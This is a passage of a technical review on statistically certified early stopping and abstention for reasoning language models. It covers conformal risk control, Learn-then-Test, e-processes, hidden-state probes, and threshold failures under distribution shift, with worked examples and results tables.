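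Xie and colleagues used the same calibration with other scores. On GSM-MC, trace length led to 4.5% false stops and caught 32% of the ill-posed questions, low confidence in a trial answer led to 5.1% and caught 37%, and the entropy of the trial answer led to 4.8% and caught 45%. All three false-stop rates were close to the limit, but the uncertainty phrases caught 71% of the ill-posed questions. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-14B, with a nearly identical calibration, led to 6% false stops and caught 88% of the ill-posed questions, as many as the phrases did for that model. With some of these scores, the false-stop rate exceeded the limit on test sets from other sources, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

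### An upper and a lower threshold

Ill-posed questions are only one reason to stop. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) control errors that depend on whether answers are correct. At regular points in a trace, their system obtains a trial answer and a score for the model's confidence in it. The system returns the trial answer if the score reaches the *upper threshold* and abstains if the score falls to the *lower threshold*. The lower threshold rises along an S-shaped curve as the trace uses up its token budget, so a trace needs more confidence to continue as it gets longer.

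The risk at the upper threshold is the share of all questions on which the system stops there with a wrong answer. It differs from the error rate among the answers the system returns early. If the system stops on 10% of questions at the upper threshold and half of those answers are wrong, the error rate among them is 50%, but the risk is 5%.

The risk at the lower threshold uses a more unusual loss, which is the share of an abandoned trace's remaining steps at which the trial answer would have been correct. A trace that would have been correct at four of its last ten steps has a loss of 0.4. A trace that would have been correct only at the last of ten steps has a loss of 0.1, although abandoning it gives up a correct final answer. If every abandoned trace were like this, a limit of 5% would allow the system to abandon half of all questions, even though the model would have solved all the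 abandoned ones.

### The finite-sample margin

An operator who looks for the cheapest threshold that just meets a limit tends to pick one that was lucky on the held-out traces. Wang and colleagues therefore add a margin to the observed risk and require the sum to be within the limit. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

margin = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of held-out traces and 1 − δ is the confidence. With 500 traces and 95% confidence, it is √(3.00/1000) ≈ 0.055. A limit of 10% then requires an observed risk of at most 4.5%, or 22 wrong early answers in 500 traces.

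This margin is valid for one threshold that the operator fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues use it to search a grid of thresholds, assuming that the risk only rises or only falls as the threshold changes. They mention that the operator could divide δ by the number of candidates, but they don't do so in their experiments. With 100 candidates, the margin would grow to 0.087, and a threshold would pass only if it produced at most six errors in 500 traces. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves the guarantee for this stricter version. If no threshold passes, the algorithm reports that the limit is unattainable.

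In their main check, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They split the problems at random 40 times, using 50 for calibration each time. The risk on the remaining problems stayed below the target with the margin, but exceeded it in many splits without the margin, especially at the lower threshold, whose more flexible curve can more easily fit chance patterns. However, the margin for 50 traces is 0.17 at 95% confidence, so no limit below 17% can pass even if the held-out traces contain no errors. This check is therefore little help to an operator who needs a strict limit.

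Wang and colleagues also tested two larger language models and a vision-language model, on datasets that included science questions and visual mathematics. In their plots of token savings, the upper threshold accounted for most of the savings when three questions in four were solvable. When at least half were unsolvable, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the end of their budget. Adding the lower threshold in those cases saved tokens at similar accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, a probe was the most efficient score. It may do less well on new problems, because they trained it on AIME problems from the same years as nearly all their AIME test problems.

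Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, reran the method on 12 combinations of models and mathematics datasets, again with 50 calibration traces. With only an upper threshold and the entropy of the trial answer as the score, the method reached 68.3% accuracy using at most 80% of the tokens and 54.5% using at most half. The highest accuracy at full token use was 72.6%.

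When both thresholds are in use, the lower one changes which traces reach the upper one. Wang and colleagues choose the upper threshold first and then the lower one, which they say involves "some loss of theoretical rigor". As long as the upper risk is a share of all questions, abandoning some traces can't increase it, but the error rate among returned answers can rise. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong and the lower threshold then removes 60 correct ones, the error rate rises from 5% to 7.1%.

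### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a way to search many thresholds without dividing δ and without assuming that the risk moves in one direction. For each threshold, they test the hypothesis that its true risk is above the limit. The p-value bounds the probability of seeing so few errors if that hypothesis were true, and the threshold passes if the p-value is at most δ. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality,

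p = exp(−2n × (α − observed risk)²),

for an observed risk below α. Requiring p ≤ δ leads back to the margin above. When each trace either has an error or doesn't, the operator can calculate the probability exactly from the binomial distribution. With 500 traces and a limit of 10%, the exact test accepts up to 38 errors instead of 22.

Before looking at the held-out results, the operator lists the thresholds from most to least cautious, then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. Suppose upper thresholds of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 cause 12, 21 and 34 errors in 500 traces, and 0.80 causes 46. The first three pass and the fourth fails, so testing stops. The operator can use any of the three that passed, and would probably choose 0.85 because it saves the most tokens.

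No correction is necessary because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first one on the list, meaning the first whose true risk is above the limit. This happens with probability at most δ. All the certified thresholds are therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the model, the score or the length of the list. The operator can also choose among them using the same held-out traces.

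Testing thresholds in a fixed order works badly if the limit applies to the error rate among selected cases, as it does for selective accuracy. The most cautious threshold may select only 20 cases. Even if all 20 are correct, the test can't rule out an error rate above 5%, because a system with a 5% error rate gets 20 in a row right 36% of the time. Testing then ends at the first threshold, although later ones that select more cases might have passed. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), which certifies a system that suppresses hospital alarms, avoids the fixed order for this reason. It also separates two kinds of failure. If the observed error rate is above the limit, the model isn't good enough, but if only the statistical bound is above it, the model might pass with more data.

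### A learned rule against a fixed token budget

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, use Learn-then-Test to find out when a learned stopping rule is worth having. Their system either returns a trial answer early or lets the model finish, so it never abstains. A question is *lost* if the early answer is wrong but the model would have answered correctly after full reasoning. Dong and colleagues limit the share of lost questions to 5% with 95% confidence.

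The simplest rule cuts off every trace after the same number of tokens. Other rules use a single signal, such as confidence or agreement between successive answers. The learned rule uses eight features, including the number of tokens so far, the confidence in the trial answer and how long that answer has stayed the same. Dong and colleagues tested 15 combinations of four models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, and five benchmarks. For each combination, they split the questions in half 50 times, certified the rules on one half and measured them on the other. The table shows the share of tokens saved for some of these combinations.

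| Model and benchmark | Fixed budget | Single signals | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 33.6% | 38.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 13.7% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 4.0% | 2.1% | 11.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 20.5% | 12.5% | 22.7% |

The single-signal rules save less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. If the model sometimes assigns high confidence to a wrong trial answer that further reasoning would have corrected, a confidence rule needs a very high threshold to stay within 5%, so it rarely stops early. The learned rule does best on mathematics with the Qwen3 models because it combines signals. Without the confidence features, its saving there falls by 9.7 percentage points on average.

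The learned rule also does better than the fixed budget on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models solve there, the answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed budget has to be long enough for those questions, while the learned rule can stop sooner on others. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, full reasoning ends in a wrong answer on 18–41% of questions. Stopping early on these questions can't lose a correct final answer, and the fixed budget stops every one that runs past its limit.

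The comparison also depends on the limit and on prices. As Dong and colleagues raised the limit from 5% to 20%, the better rule changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations. The learned rule requests up to 14 trial answers per question. If a provider charges for resending the text each time, the rule's lead on mathematics disappears when the price per resent token is 3–8% of the price of an output token. An operator who doesn't know which rule will be better can certify both, each with half of δ, and use the cheaper one, which saved 23.7% on average.

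Both rules stayed within the limit. In every combination, the average share of lost questions was at most 3.4% for the fixed budget and 3.6% for the learned rule. Across all rules and splits, the share on the test half exceeded 5% in 3.6% of cases.

The choice of test mattered more than most differences between rules. Replacing the exact binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality cut the learned rule's average saving from 22.7% to 0.9%. Keeping the exact test but dividing δ among all the thresholds lowered the saving to 13.8%. At a limit of 5%, the exact test can certify a rule that makes no errors on 59 held-out questions, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 600.

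### Matching the training label to the certified risk

Dong and colleagues train their rule for returning early answers to predict whether stopping is safe, meaning that it doesn't give a wrong answer where full reasoning would have given a correct one. The more obvious label is whether the trial answer is correct. The two labels differ only when the trial answer and the answer after full reasoning are both wrong. Stopping then doesn't add to the certified risk, but a rule trained on correctness learns to continue reasoning.

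These cases are common on MMLU-Pro, where the learned rule for R1-Llama-8B saves 23.9% of tokens with the safe-to-stop label and 7.6% with the correctness label. On mathematics with Qwen3, the correctness label reduces the saving by 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points. The correctness label does better in only three of the 15 combinations, so matching the label to the risk usually helps.

*Thought calibration* (2025), an earlier study that certifies thresholds for probes on hidden states, supports the same conclusion. Its probe trained on correctness was overconfident because the test set included unsolvable problems, and was the worst calibrated of the probes at strict limits. On test problems similar to the training data, the best versions cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% without reducing accuracy.

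A system that abstains needs a different label from the one Davidov and colleagues use. They label each trace by whether its final answer is correct, which suits a limit on how many successful traces the system may stop.

### What a weak probe gives up

Dong and colleagues also tested a linear classifier on Qwen3-8B's hidden states. It separated safe from unsafe stopping points poorly, with an AUROC of 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, where 0.5 is chance. Yet it lost only 2.2% and 3.3% of questions, within the 5% limit. The poor separation reduced the token savings instead. On MATH-500, the classifier saved 14.1% of tokens, barely more than the fixed budget and far less than the learned rule's 25.2%. On MMLU-Pro, it saved 18.9%, less than either the fixed budget or the learned rule.

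For R1-Llama-8B on GSM8K, the procedure certified some thresholds of the learned rule in every split, but none used less compute than full reasoning. These thresholds were so conservative that the system hardly ever stopped early, yet it still spent compute on trial answers. It therefore fell back on full reasoning every time, which preserves the guarantee but doesn't reduce compute.

By contrast, the quantile-of-maxima method still stops up to 5% of well-posed traces when the score is useless, but it stops ill-posed ones no more often. The guarantee limits false stops but doesn't ensure any correct ones.

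### A guarantee about the score alone

Lee and colleagues' method needs no held-out traces. It tracks an imaginary stake that starts at 1, grows when the score is above its own slow-moving average, and shrinks when the score is below it. If the score has no tendency to rise above that average, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α during the trace is at most α. This bound comes from the same inequality that Einbinder and colleagues use for exact values. With α = 0.05, the system returns the trial answer once the stake reaches 20. A second stake grows when the score falls, and the system abstains if it reaches its own limit.

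This guarantee covers how the score moves, not whether the answer is correct. If a model becomes steadily more confident in a wrong answer, the system stops and returns it without violating the guarantee. The method still reached 57.4% accuracy on at most half the tokens when it used the stability of the trial answers as the score, compared with 44.1% for the best two-threshold version of Conformal Thinking in the same tests. Lee and colleagues also report that calibrating Conformal Thinking on 50 traces became infeasible at strict limits, as the size of the margin would suggest.

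### Error limits and expected reward

A certified limit on one error rate doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward J. Suppose an operator limits the stop rate among traces that would succeed to 5%, with a base accuracy of 0.88 and r = 0.5. By the stop-rate test, the rule beats never stopping only if it also stops more than 37% of the traces that would fail, which the certificate doesn't cover. With a random score, the system would stop 5% of all traces and lose an average of 0.38 on each, or 0.019 per problem.

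Whether the rule raises or lowers J depends on how common ill-posed questions are. Suppose r = 0.5, every falsely stopped trace would have ended in a correct answer, and finishing an ill-posed question earns nothing. With the rates on GSM-MC, the rule loses 0.027 per well-posed question and gains 0.35 per ill-posed one. It therefore lowers J if fewer than about 7% of questions are ill-posed.

A limit on the error rate among returned answers can force the system to abstain often. If a model is wrong on 57% of problems, as Qwen was on OlympiadBench, and the limit is 10%, a system with coverage c returns wrong answers on at most 0.10c of the problems and withholds them on at most 1 − c. So 0.57 ≤ 0.10c + (1 − c), which means c is at most 0.48 and the system has to abstain on at least 52% of problems. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that this minimum applies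 to any rule, even one that can identify every wrong answer. Real rules abstain more. Davidov and colleagues' rule abstained on 90% of problems when it met the 10% limit, with 91% selective accuracy. At r = 0.3, that gives J = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.36, less than the 0.43 from never stopping.

Rules that return an early answer give up some reward to save tokens by design. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, the learned rule halved the token count and lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 93.9%. J measures only the 2.9-percentage-point loss, so the operator has to decide separately whether the saved tokens justify it.

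An operator who cares about J can instead use Learn-then-Test to certify that the rule beats never stopping. The test is whether the share of stopped traces that would have ended correct is below r. In the earlier example with r = 0.5, 44 of the 104 stopped traces would have ended correct. If the true share were one half, a count of 44 or lower would occur about 7% of the time, so the threshold narrowly fails at 95% confidence. With twice as many traces in the same proportions, that probability would be 1.6% and the threshold would pass. Because the test counts only stopped traces, the list of thresholds should begin with one that stops enough traces to have a chance of passing.

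## When the data change after the threshold is set

The guarantees for certified thresholds hold only if new cases resemble the held-out ones. If a tutoring service starts receiving different problems, its threshold may no longer give the guaranteed accuracy, even if the probe still ranks the problems perfectly.

Suppose the estimates on the held-out set follow a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, and the teacher has time for one problem in five. The service sets T = 0.716, because 20% of the distribution lies below that point. Then a new school joins, and the mean estimate falls to 0.6 with the same spread. T is now 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the service refuses 88% of the problems and sends them to the teacher, who has time for only 20%. If the mean had risen to 0.9 instead, the service would refuse only 3%.

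The same calculation applies to *conformal prediction*, which produces sets of possible answers. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), the coverage on new data is the cumulative distribution of the new scores, evaluated at the old threshold. A plot of selective accuracy against the abstention rate can't reveal the problem, because it covers every possible threshold without showing which one the service uses.

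### Harder problems or wrong estimates

The mean estimate could have fallen for two reasons. The new problems may be harder, in which case the estimates are still right. Or they may be no harder than before, and the probe underestimates each value by 0.2, perhaps because the new students write in an unfamiliar style. The estimates look the same either way. The table gives the expected reward J in both cases for r = 0.716, so that T equals r. (The normal curve puts a few values above 1, which makes little difference here.)

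| What changed | Keep T = 0.716 | Refit T to refuse 20% | Answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems are harder, estimates are right | 0.722 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| Problems are the same, estimates are 0.2 too low | 0.747 | 0.811 | 0.800 |

If the problems get harder, the best policy is to refuse 88% of them, although the teacher may not have time to handle that many. If the estimates become too low, keeping the old threshold T is worse than never abstaining, but refitting T to refuse 20% of the problems recovers all of the lost performance.

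An operator can refit T without labels but needs outcomes to know whether refitting is correct. The model would solve 58% of the refused problems in the first case and 78% in the second. If the operator lets the model finish 100 of these problems, the estimated solve rate has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart.

If only the mix of problems has changed, the old labels are still useful. Rabanser and Papernot list *importance weighting* among the remedies. If olympiad problems made up 20% of the held-out set and now make up 80%, the operator counts each held-out olympiad problem four times and each school exercise a quarter of a time, then chooses T on the weighted data. This works only if an estimate still means the same thing for each kind of problem. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest statistical tests that compare old and new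 inputs, which can detect a change but can't show whether the estimates are still right.

A change in the inputs is called a *covariate shift*. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats that then has to recognise paintings of them. The labels still mean the same thing, but the classifier's confidence may no longer reflect how likely it is to be correct.

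### A good ranking with a bad threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its preference for "yes" over "no" still ranked the conclusions well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but all the scores lay on the "yes" side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Across 90 combinations of models and prompts, accuracy depended closely on how far the scores were from the cut-off, while the ranking changed much less. A threshold on a value estimate can fail in the same way, although these were yes-or-no answers rather than decisions to abstain.

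Probes show a similar pattern when the writing style changes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise correct medical answers in textbook prose, then tested them on the same kind of material in the style of patients, clinical notes and internet slang. The average AUROC fell by about 0.10 from 0.78, but for one model the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles. Some of that range may be noise, since each style had only 200 test statements. New medical specialties lowered the AUROC by only 0.03, but two other exam datasets lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21, so some shifts also make probes much worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

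Correcting the estimates on old data doesn't guarantee a good threshold on new data. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, recalibrated language models' confidence on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied a threshold equal to r on another, PopQA. At r = 0.75, the transferred threshold scored lower than telling the models to answer or reply "I abstain". In Moon's main comparison, that instruction made the models abstain on 91% of questions, so the transferred threshold did worse than a policy close to always abstaining.

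Both causes of failure can occur together. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial classifiers. The system handled a request automatically if the classifier's confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed it to a person. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

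Part of this gap is justified, because the classifier is less accurate in most other languages. But when Yao and colleagues adjusted every language to the same share of correct answers, English still led by 8.5 percentage points on average. An operator would not have noticed the gap from the error rate among handled requests, which was 5.1% in English and at most 8.1% elsewhere. The usual calibration error would not have revealed it either, because it didn't differ detectably between English and any other language for this model.

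Yao and colleagues reduced the gap most by first translating the requests into English, which reversed the change in the data. Before translation, among requests that the three classifiers got right in both languages, the classifiers handled the English version more often by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Translation reduced this difference to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

Another remedy is to train the estimator on more varied data. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a separate model to predict a question-answering system's mistakes, using some questions from outside the system's original domain. At 80% accuracy, the system could then answer 56% of a mixed test set, compared with 48% when it relied on its own probabilities. The extra questions helped even when they came from a different domain than the test questions.

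### Updating the probe during a trace

*Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the probe adapt to each problem while the model reasons. The system stops when the score is high enough and returns the current trial answer, but it never abstains.

The probe has one weight for each of the model's 5,120 last-layer activations, plus a constant b. At the start of every problem, the system resets the weights w to the same starting values. At each reasoning step, it then does the following:

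1. It averages the activations over the step to get a vector x.
2. It computes the score s = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))).
3. If s has reached the threshold, it stops and returns the trial answer.
4. Otherwise, it treats the step as an example with label 0 and adjusts the probe to reduce the squared error s².

With a learning rate of 0.01, the adjustment is

w ← w − 0.01 × 2s²(1 − s) × x,

and b changes in the same way, with 1 in place of x. Suppose s = 0.60 and the squared length of x is 100. If the next step has the same activations, w·x + b is lower by 0.29 and the score falls to 0.53. If the next step's activations are at right angles to x, the adjustment hardly affects its score. The updates therefore lower the scores of steps that resemble earlier ones, so that a step of a new kind stands out.

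The label 0 is a convention and doesn't mean that the trial answer is wrong. If the model finds the right answer immediately and then checks it repeatedly, each check that scores below the threshold further lowers the score of similar steps.

Good starting weights should make the score rise when the model first reaches the correct answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues ran the updates along traces for 3,000 maths problems and compared each score with a true label that was 0 before the first correct trial answer and 1 from then on. They then adjusted the starting weights to reduce the squared differences.

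They then used Learn-then-Test on 1,000 held-out problems to choose the threshold. The test certifies the whole procedure, including the updates. The test is valid because the system resets the probe for each problem, so each problem contributes one independent success or failure. If the weights carried over between problems, the outcomes would depend on each other and the binomial test would no longer apply.

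The guarantee still requires new problems to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and the model to generate its traces in the same way. Zhou, Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the method gives valid confidence estimates when the distribution shifts, but their theorem doesn't cover that case, so the method's performance on unfamiliar data has to be measured.

### Results on unfamiliar datasets

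The main experiments used traces written by DeepSeek-R1, with activations from Qwen2.5-32B. The baseline was the fixed probe from *Thought calibration*. Zhou, Wang and colleagues certified both probes at an error limit of 10% and applied them to five other benchmarks without changing the thresholds.

| Test set | Steps saved, fixed probe | Steps saved, updating probe | Errors, fixed probe | Errors, updating probe |
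|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as held-out problems | 38.0% | 47.5% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| MATH-500 | 24.8% | 63.7% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64.3% | 71.5% | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 29.3% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.9% | 26.5% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.7% | 19.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the updating probe's error rate was three times the limit. It was 30.0% in all ten repetitions with different random seeds, so bad luck in training doesn't explain it. On MATH-500, the error rate was far below the limit, so the system could have stopped earlier. The 15% on AIME 2024 could be due to chance, since that set has only 30 problems. A more complex version of the probe, which adds learned projections of the activations, reduced the error rate to 21% on GPQA-Diamond and 10% on AIME 2024.

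The updating probe saved more steps than the fixed probe on every test set, but it never made fewer errors. Some of its advantage may just come from stopping earlier. On MATH-500, the fixed probe could also have saved more steps with a lower threshold, so a fairer comparison would measure the savings at equal error rates.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues also define errors leniently. They count an error only if the system stops before the first correct trial answer, so if the model reaches the right answer, then switches to a wrong one and stops there, the result counts as a success. They also leave out problems the model never solves.

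It isn't clear how much the updates contribute. The same simple probe with ordinary training and no updates saved 23.9% of steps, about half as many as the full method, but this comparison changes the training as well. No experiment used the specially trained starting weights with the updates switched off. Varying the learning rate a hundredfold changed the savings by only 0.2 percentage points, which would be surprising if the updates produced most of the savings.

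### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Lee and colleagues' method has no threshold set on held-out data that could become outdated. The imaginary stake it tracks is an *e-process*, which measures the evidence against a null hypothesis as a gambler's wealth.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes the game, in which a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and places a bet before each observation. Each bet must be fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis is true, so that the expected wealth after the bet is no more than the wealth before it. Under the null hypothesis, the expected final wealth is therefore at most 1, whatever strategy the gambler follows and whenever they stop. A large wealth is evidence against the null hypothesis.

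*Ville's inequality* turns this into a limit on false alarms. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Here α is a permitted probability, not the abstention rate. For α = 0.05, the wealth has to reach 20. Suppose it does so with probability q, and the gambler stops as soon as it does. The final wealth is then at least 20 with probability q and never negative, so its average is at least 20q. Since the average can't exceed 1, q is at most 0.05.

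The 5% limit on false alarms covers all the checks together, however many there are. When the null hypothesis holds, the true false-alarm rate can be well below α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes this as the tradeoff for a guarantee that holds under unlimited monitoring.

Lee and colleagues bet that a score, such as the stability of the trial answer, will be above its own slow-moving average, in which the newest score has a weight of 5%. If φ is the difference between the two, limited to between −1 and 1, and λ is the fraction of the wealth at stake, then

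new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λφ).

The fraction λ depends only on earlier differences and is at most one half. It follows a formula from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) that raises λ after a run of gains. When λ is one half, a difference of 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.2, so the wealth passes 20 after 17 such steps. With differences of 0.1, it would take 62 steps.

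### What a wealth of 20 means

The null hypothesis is that, given the trace so far, the expected next score is no higher than the score's slow-moving average. Lee and colleagues call it the hypothesis "that stopping is unsafe" in their conclusion, but it concerns only the score, so rejecting it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

The stability score is the number of times in a row the trial answer has stayed the same, capped at eight and divided by eight. It rises from 1/8 to 1 in the same way whether the model settles on a right answer or a wrong one.

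Lee and colleagues measured how often this matters on 12 combinations of three models and four maths datasets. With α = 0.1, the system returned a wrong early answer on 25.6% of all traces where full reasoning would have given the right one. With α = 0.01, the figure was still 13.5%. Dong and colleagues certified their learned rules at a 5% limit. By the same measure, those rules lost on average at most 3.6% of questions in any of their combinations, though their models and datasets were different from Lee and colleagues'.

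The null hypothesis is also usually false in practice, because a model's trial answers tend to settle as it reasons. Under the null hypothesis, the average final wealth would be at most 1, but Lee and colleagues found averages between 158 and 1,118. They prove a weaker bound of α times the average final wealth for such cases. With α = 0.05 and an average of 158, the bound is 7.9, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

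In principle, a bet can test correctness directly. The ratio in Einbinder and colleagues' proof is the wealth from such a bet if V is exact. For a problem that starts at V = 0.8, this wealth reaches 20 when V falls to 1/6. A system that abstains at that point stops at most 5% of the traces that would have ended correct.

### How much depends on the score

Ville's inequality holds for any score that satisfies the null hypothesis, but the rule's usefulness varies greatly. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the 12 combinations, when the system may use at most half the tokens of full reasoning. Full reasoning reached 72.6%. Conformal Thinking, the baseline, set its thresholds on 50 held-out traces.

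| Score | E-process, answering early or abstaining | Conformal Thinking, answering early or abstaining | E-process, answering early only | Conformal Thinking, answering early only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trial answer | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| Entropy of the trial answer | 44.4% | 44.1% | – | 54.5% |
| Confidence in the generated text | 36.4% | 35.7% | – | 40.8% |

A dash means that no value of α made the system stop early enough to halve the token count. Lee and colleagues explain that entropy and confidence often level off near their highest values. The slow-moving average then catches up, so the differences shrink to zero and the wealth stops growing, even though the model remains confident.

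The e-process has a large lead only when both methods can abstain as well as answer early. When they can only answer early, the best e-process leads the best version of Conformal Thinking by 2.2 points. Much of the larger lead therefore comes from Conformal Thinking doing worse with a second threshold, which it has to fit on the same 50 traces.

To test the methods on changed data, Lee and colleagues set Conformal Thinking's thresholds on one model and dataset and applied them to the other models and datasets. Conformal Thinking performed much worse, and the e-process, which has no thresholds to transfer, outperformed it. But the same α doesn't produce the same error rate everywhere. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with α = 0.1, the share of wrong early answers that full reasoning would have corrected was 16.0% on MATH-500 and 40.8% on AIME. An operator who needs a particular error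 rate still has to choose α with labelled data from the new source.

The method also did well on GPQA-Diamond but had less of an advantage on a test of predicting what a program returns. With at most 20% of the tokens, Conformal Thinking was more accurate on that test, at 33.9% against 28.9%. With at most 80%, cutting off the reasoning was almost as accurate as the e-process with the stability score, at 48.6% against 49.2%. Asking for trial answers also adds 45–85% to the token count over a full trace.

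### Testing a threshold on changed data

An operator should first choose the probe, any correction to its estimates, and the threshold T using only the old data. The operator then runs the system on the new data without changing these and records the abstention rate, the error rate among the answers, the number of answers, and the share of refused cases that the model would have solved. Measuring that share requires letting the model finish some of the refused cases.

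A higher abstention rate leaves fewer answers from which to measure the error rate. If the system abstains on 88% of 500 new problems and gets 10% of the other 60 wrong, the standard error of the measured error rate is about 4 percentage points. For this reason, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) reports the results of a method that can abstain together with its abstention rate and the number of cases it answered.

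*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes a test on 18 datasets, using the fifth of the cases at one extreme of a feature related to prediction errors. On these cases, a learned rule typically raised its abstention rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a simple threshold. On three datasets, the learned rule abstained on 73–96% of these cases. Whether that is too many depends on how those cases would have turned out and on the fallback reward.

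Running the same test on a fresh sample of the old data shows how much variation to expect by chance. With 500 held-out problems and 500 new ones from the same source, an abstention rate meant to be 20% varies with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain a rise to 24% but not one to 88%.

The accuracy curve then helps find the cause. If the old T fails but the curve is as good as before, the estimates have probably moved without changing their order, and the operator can refit T. If the curve is worse, the problems may be harder or the ranking may have become unreliable. Davidov and colleagues tested only this curve when they transferred probes between GSM8K and OlympiadBench.

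Changing one thing at a time also helps, as Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto did with writing style, specialty and dataset. Reporting each new dataset separately helps too, because averages can obscure large differences. The updating probe's average error over its five unfamiliar benchmarks was 11.6%, close to the 10% limit, but the individual rates ranged from 2.3% to 30.0%.
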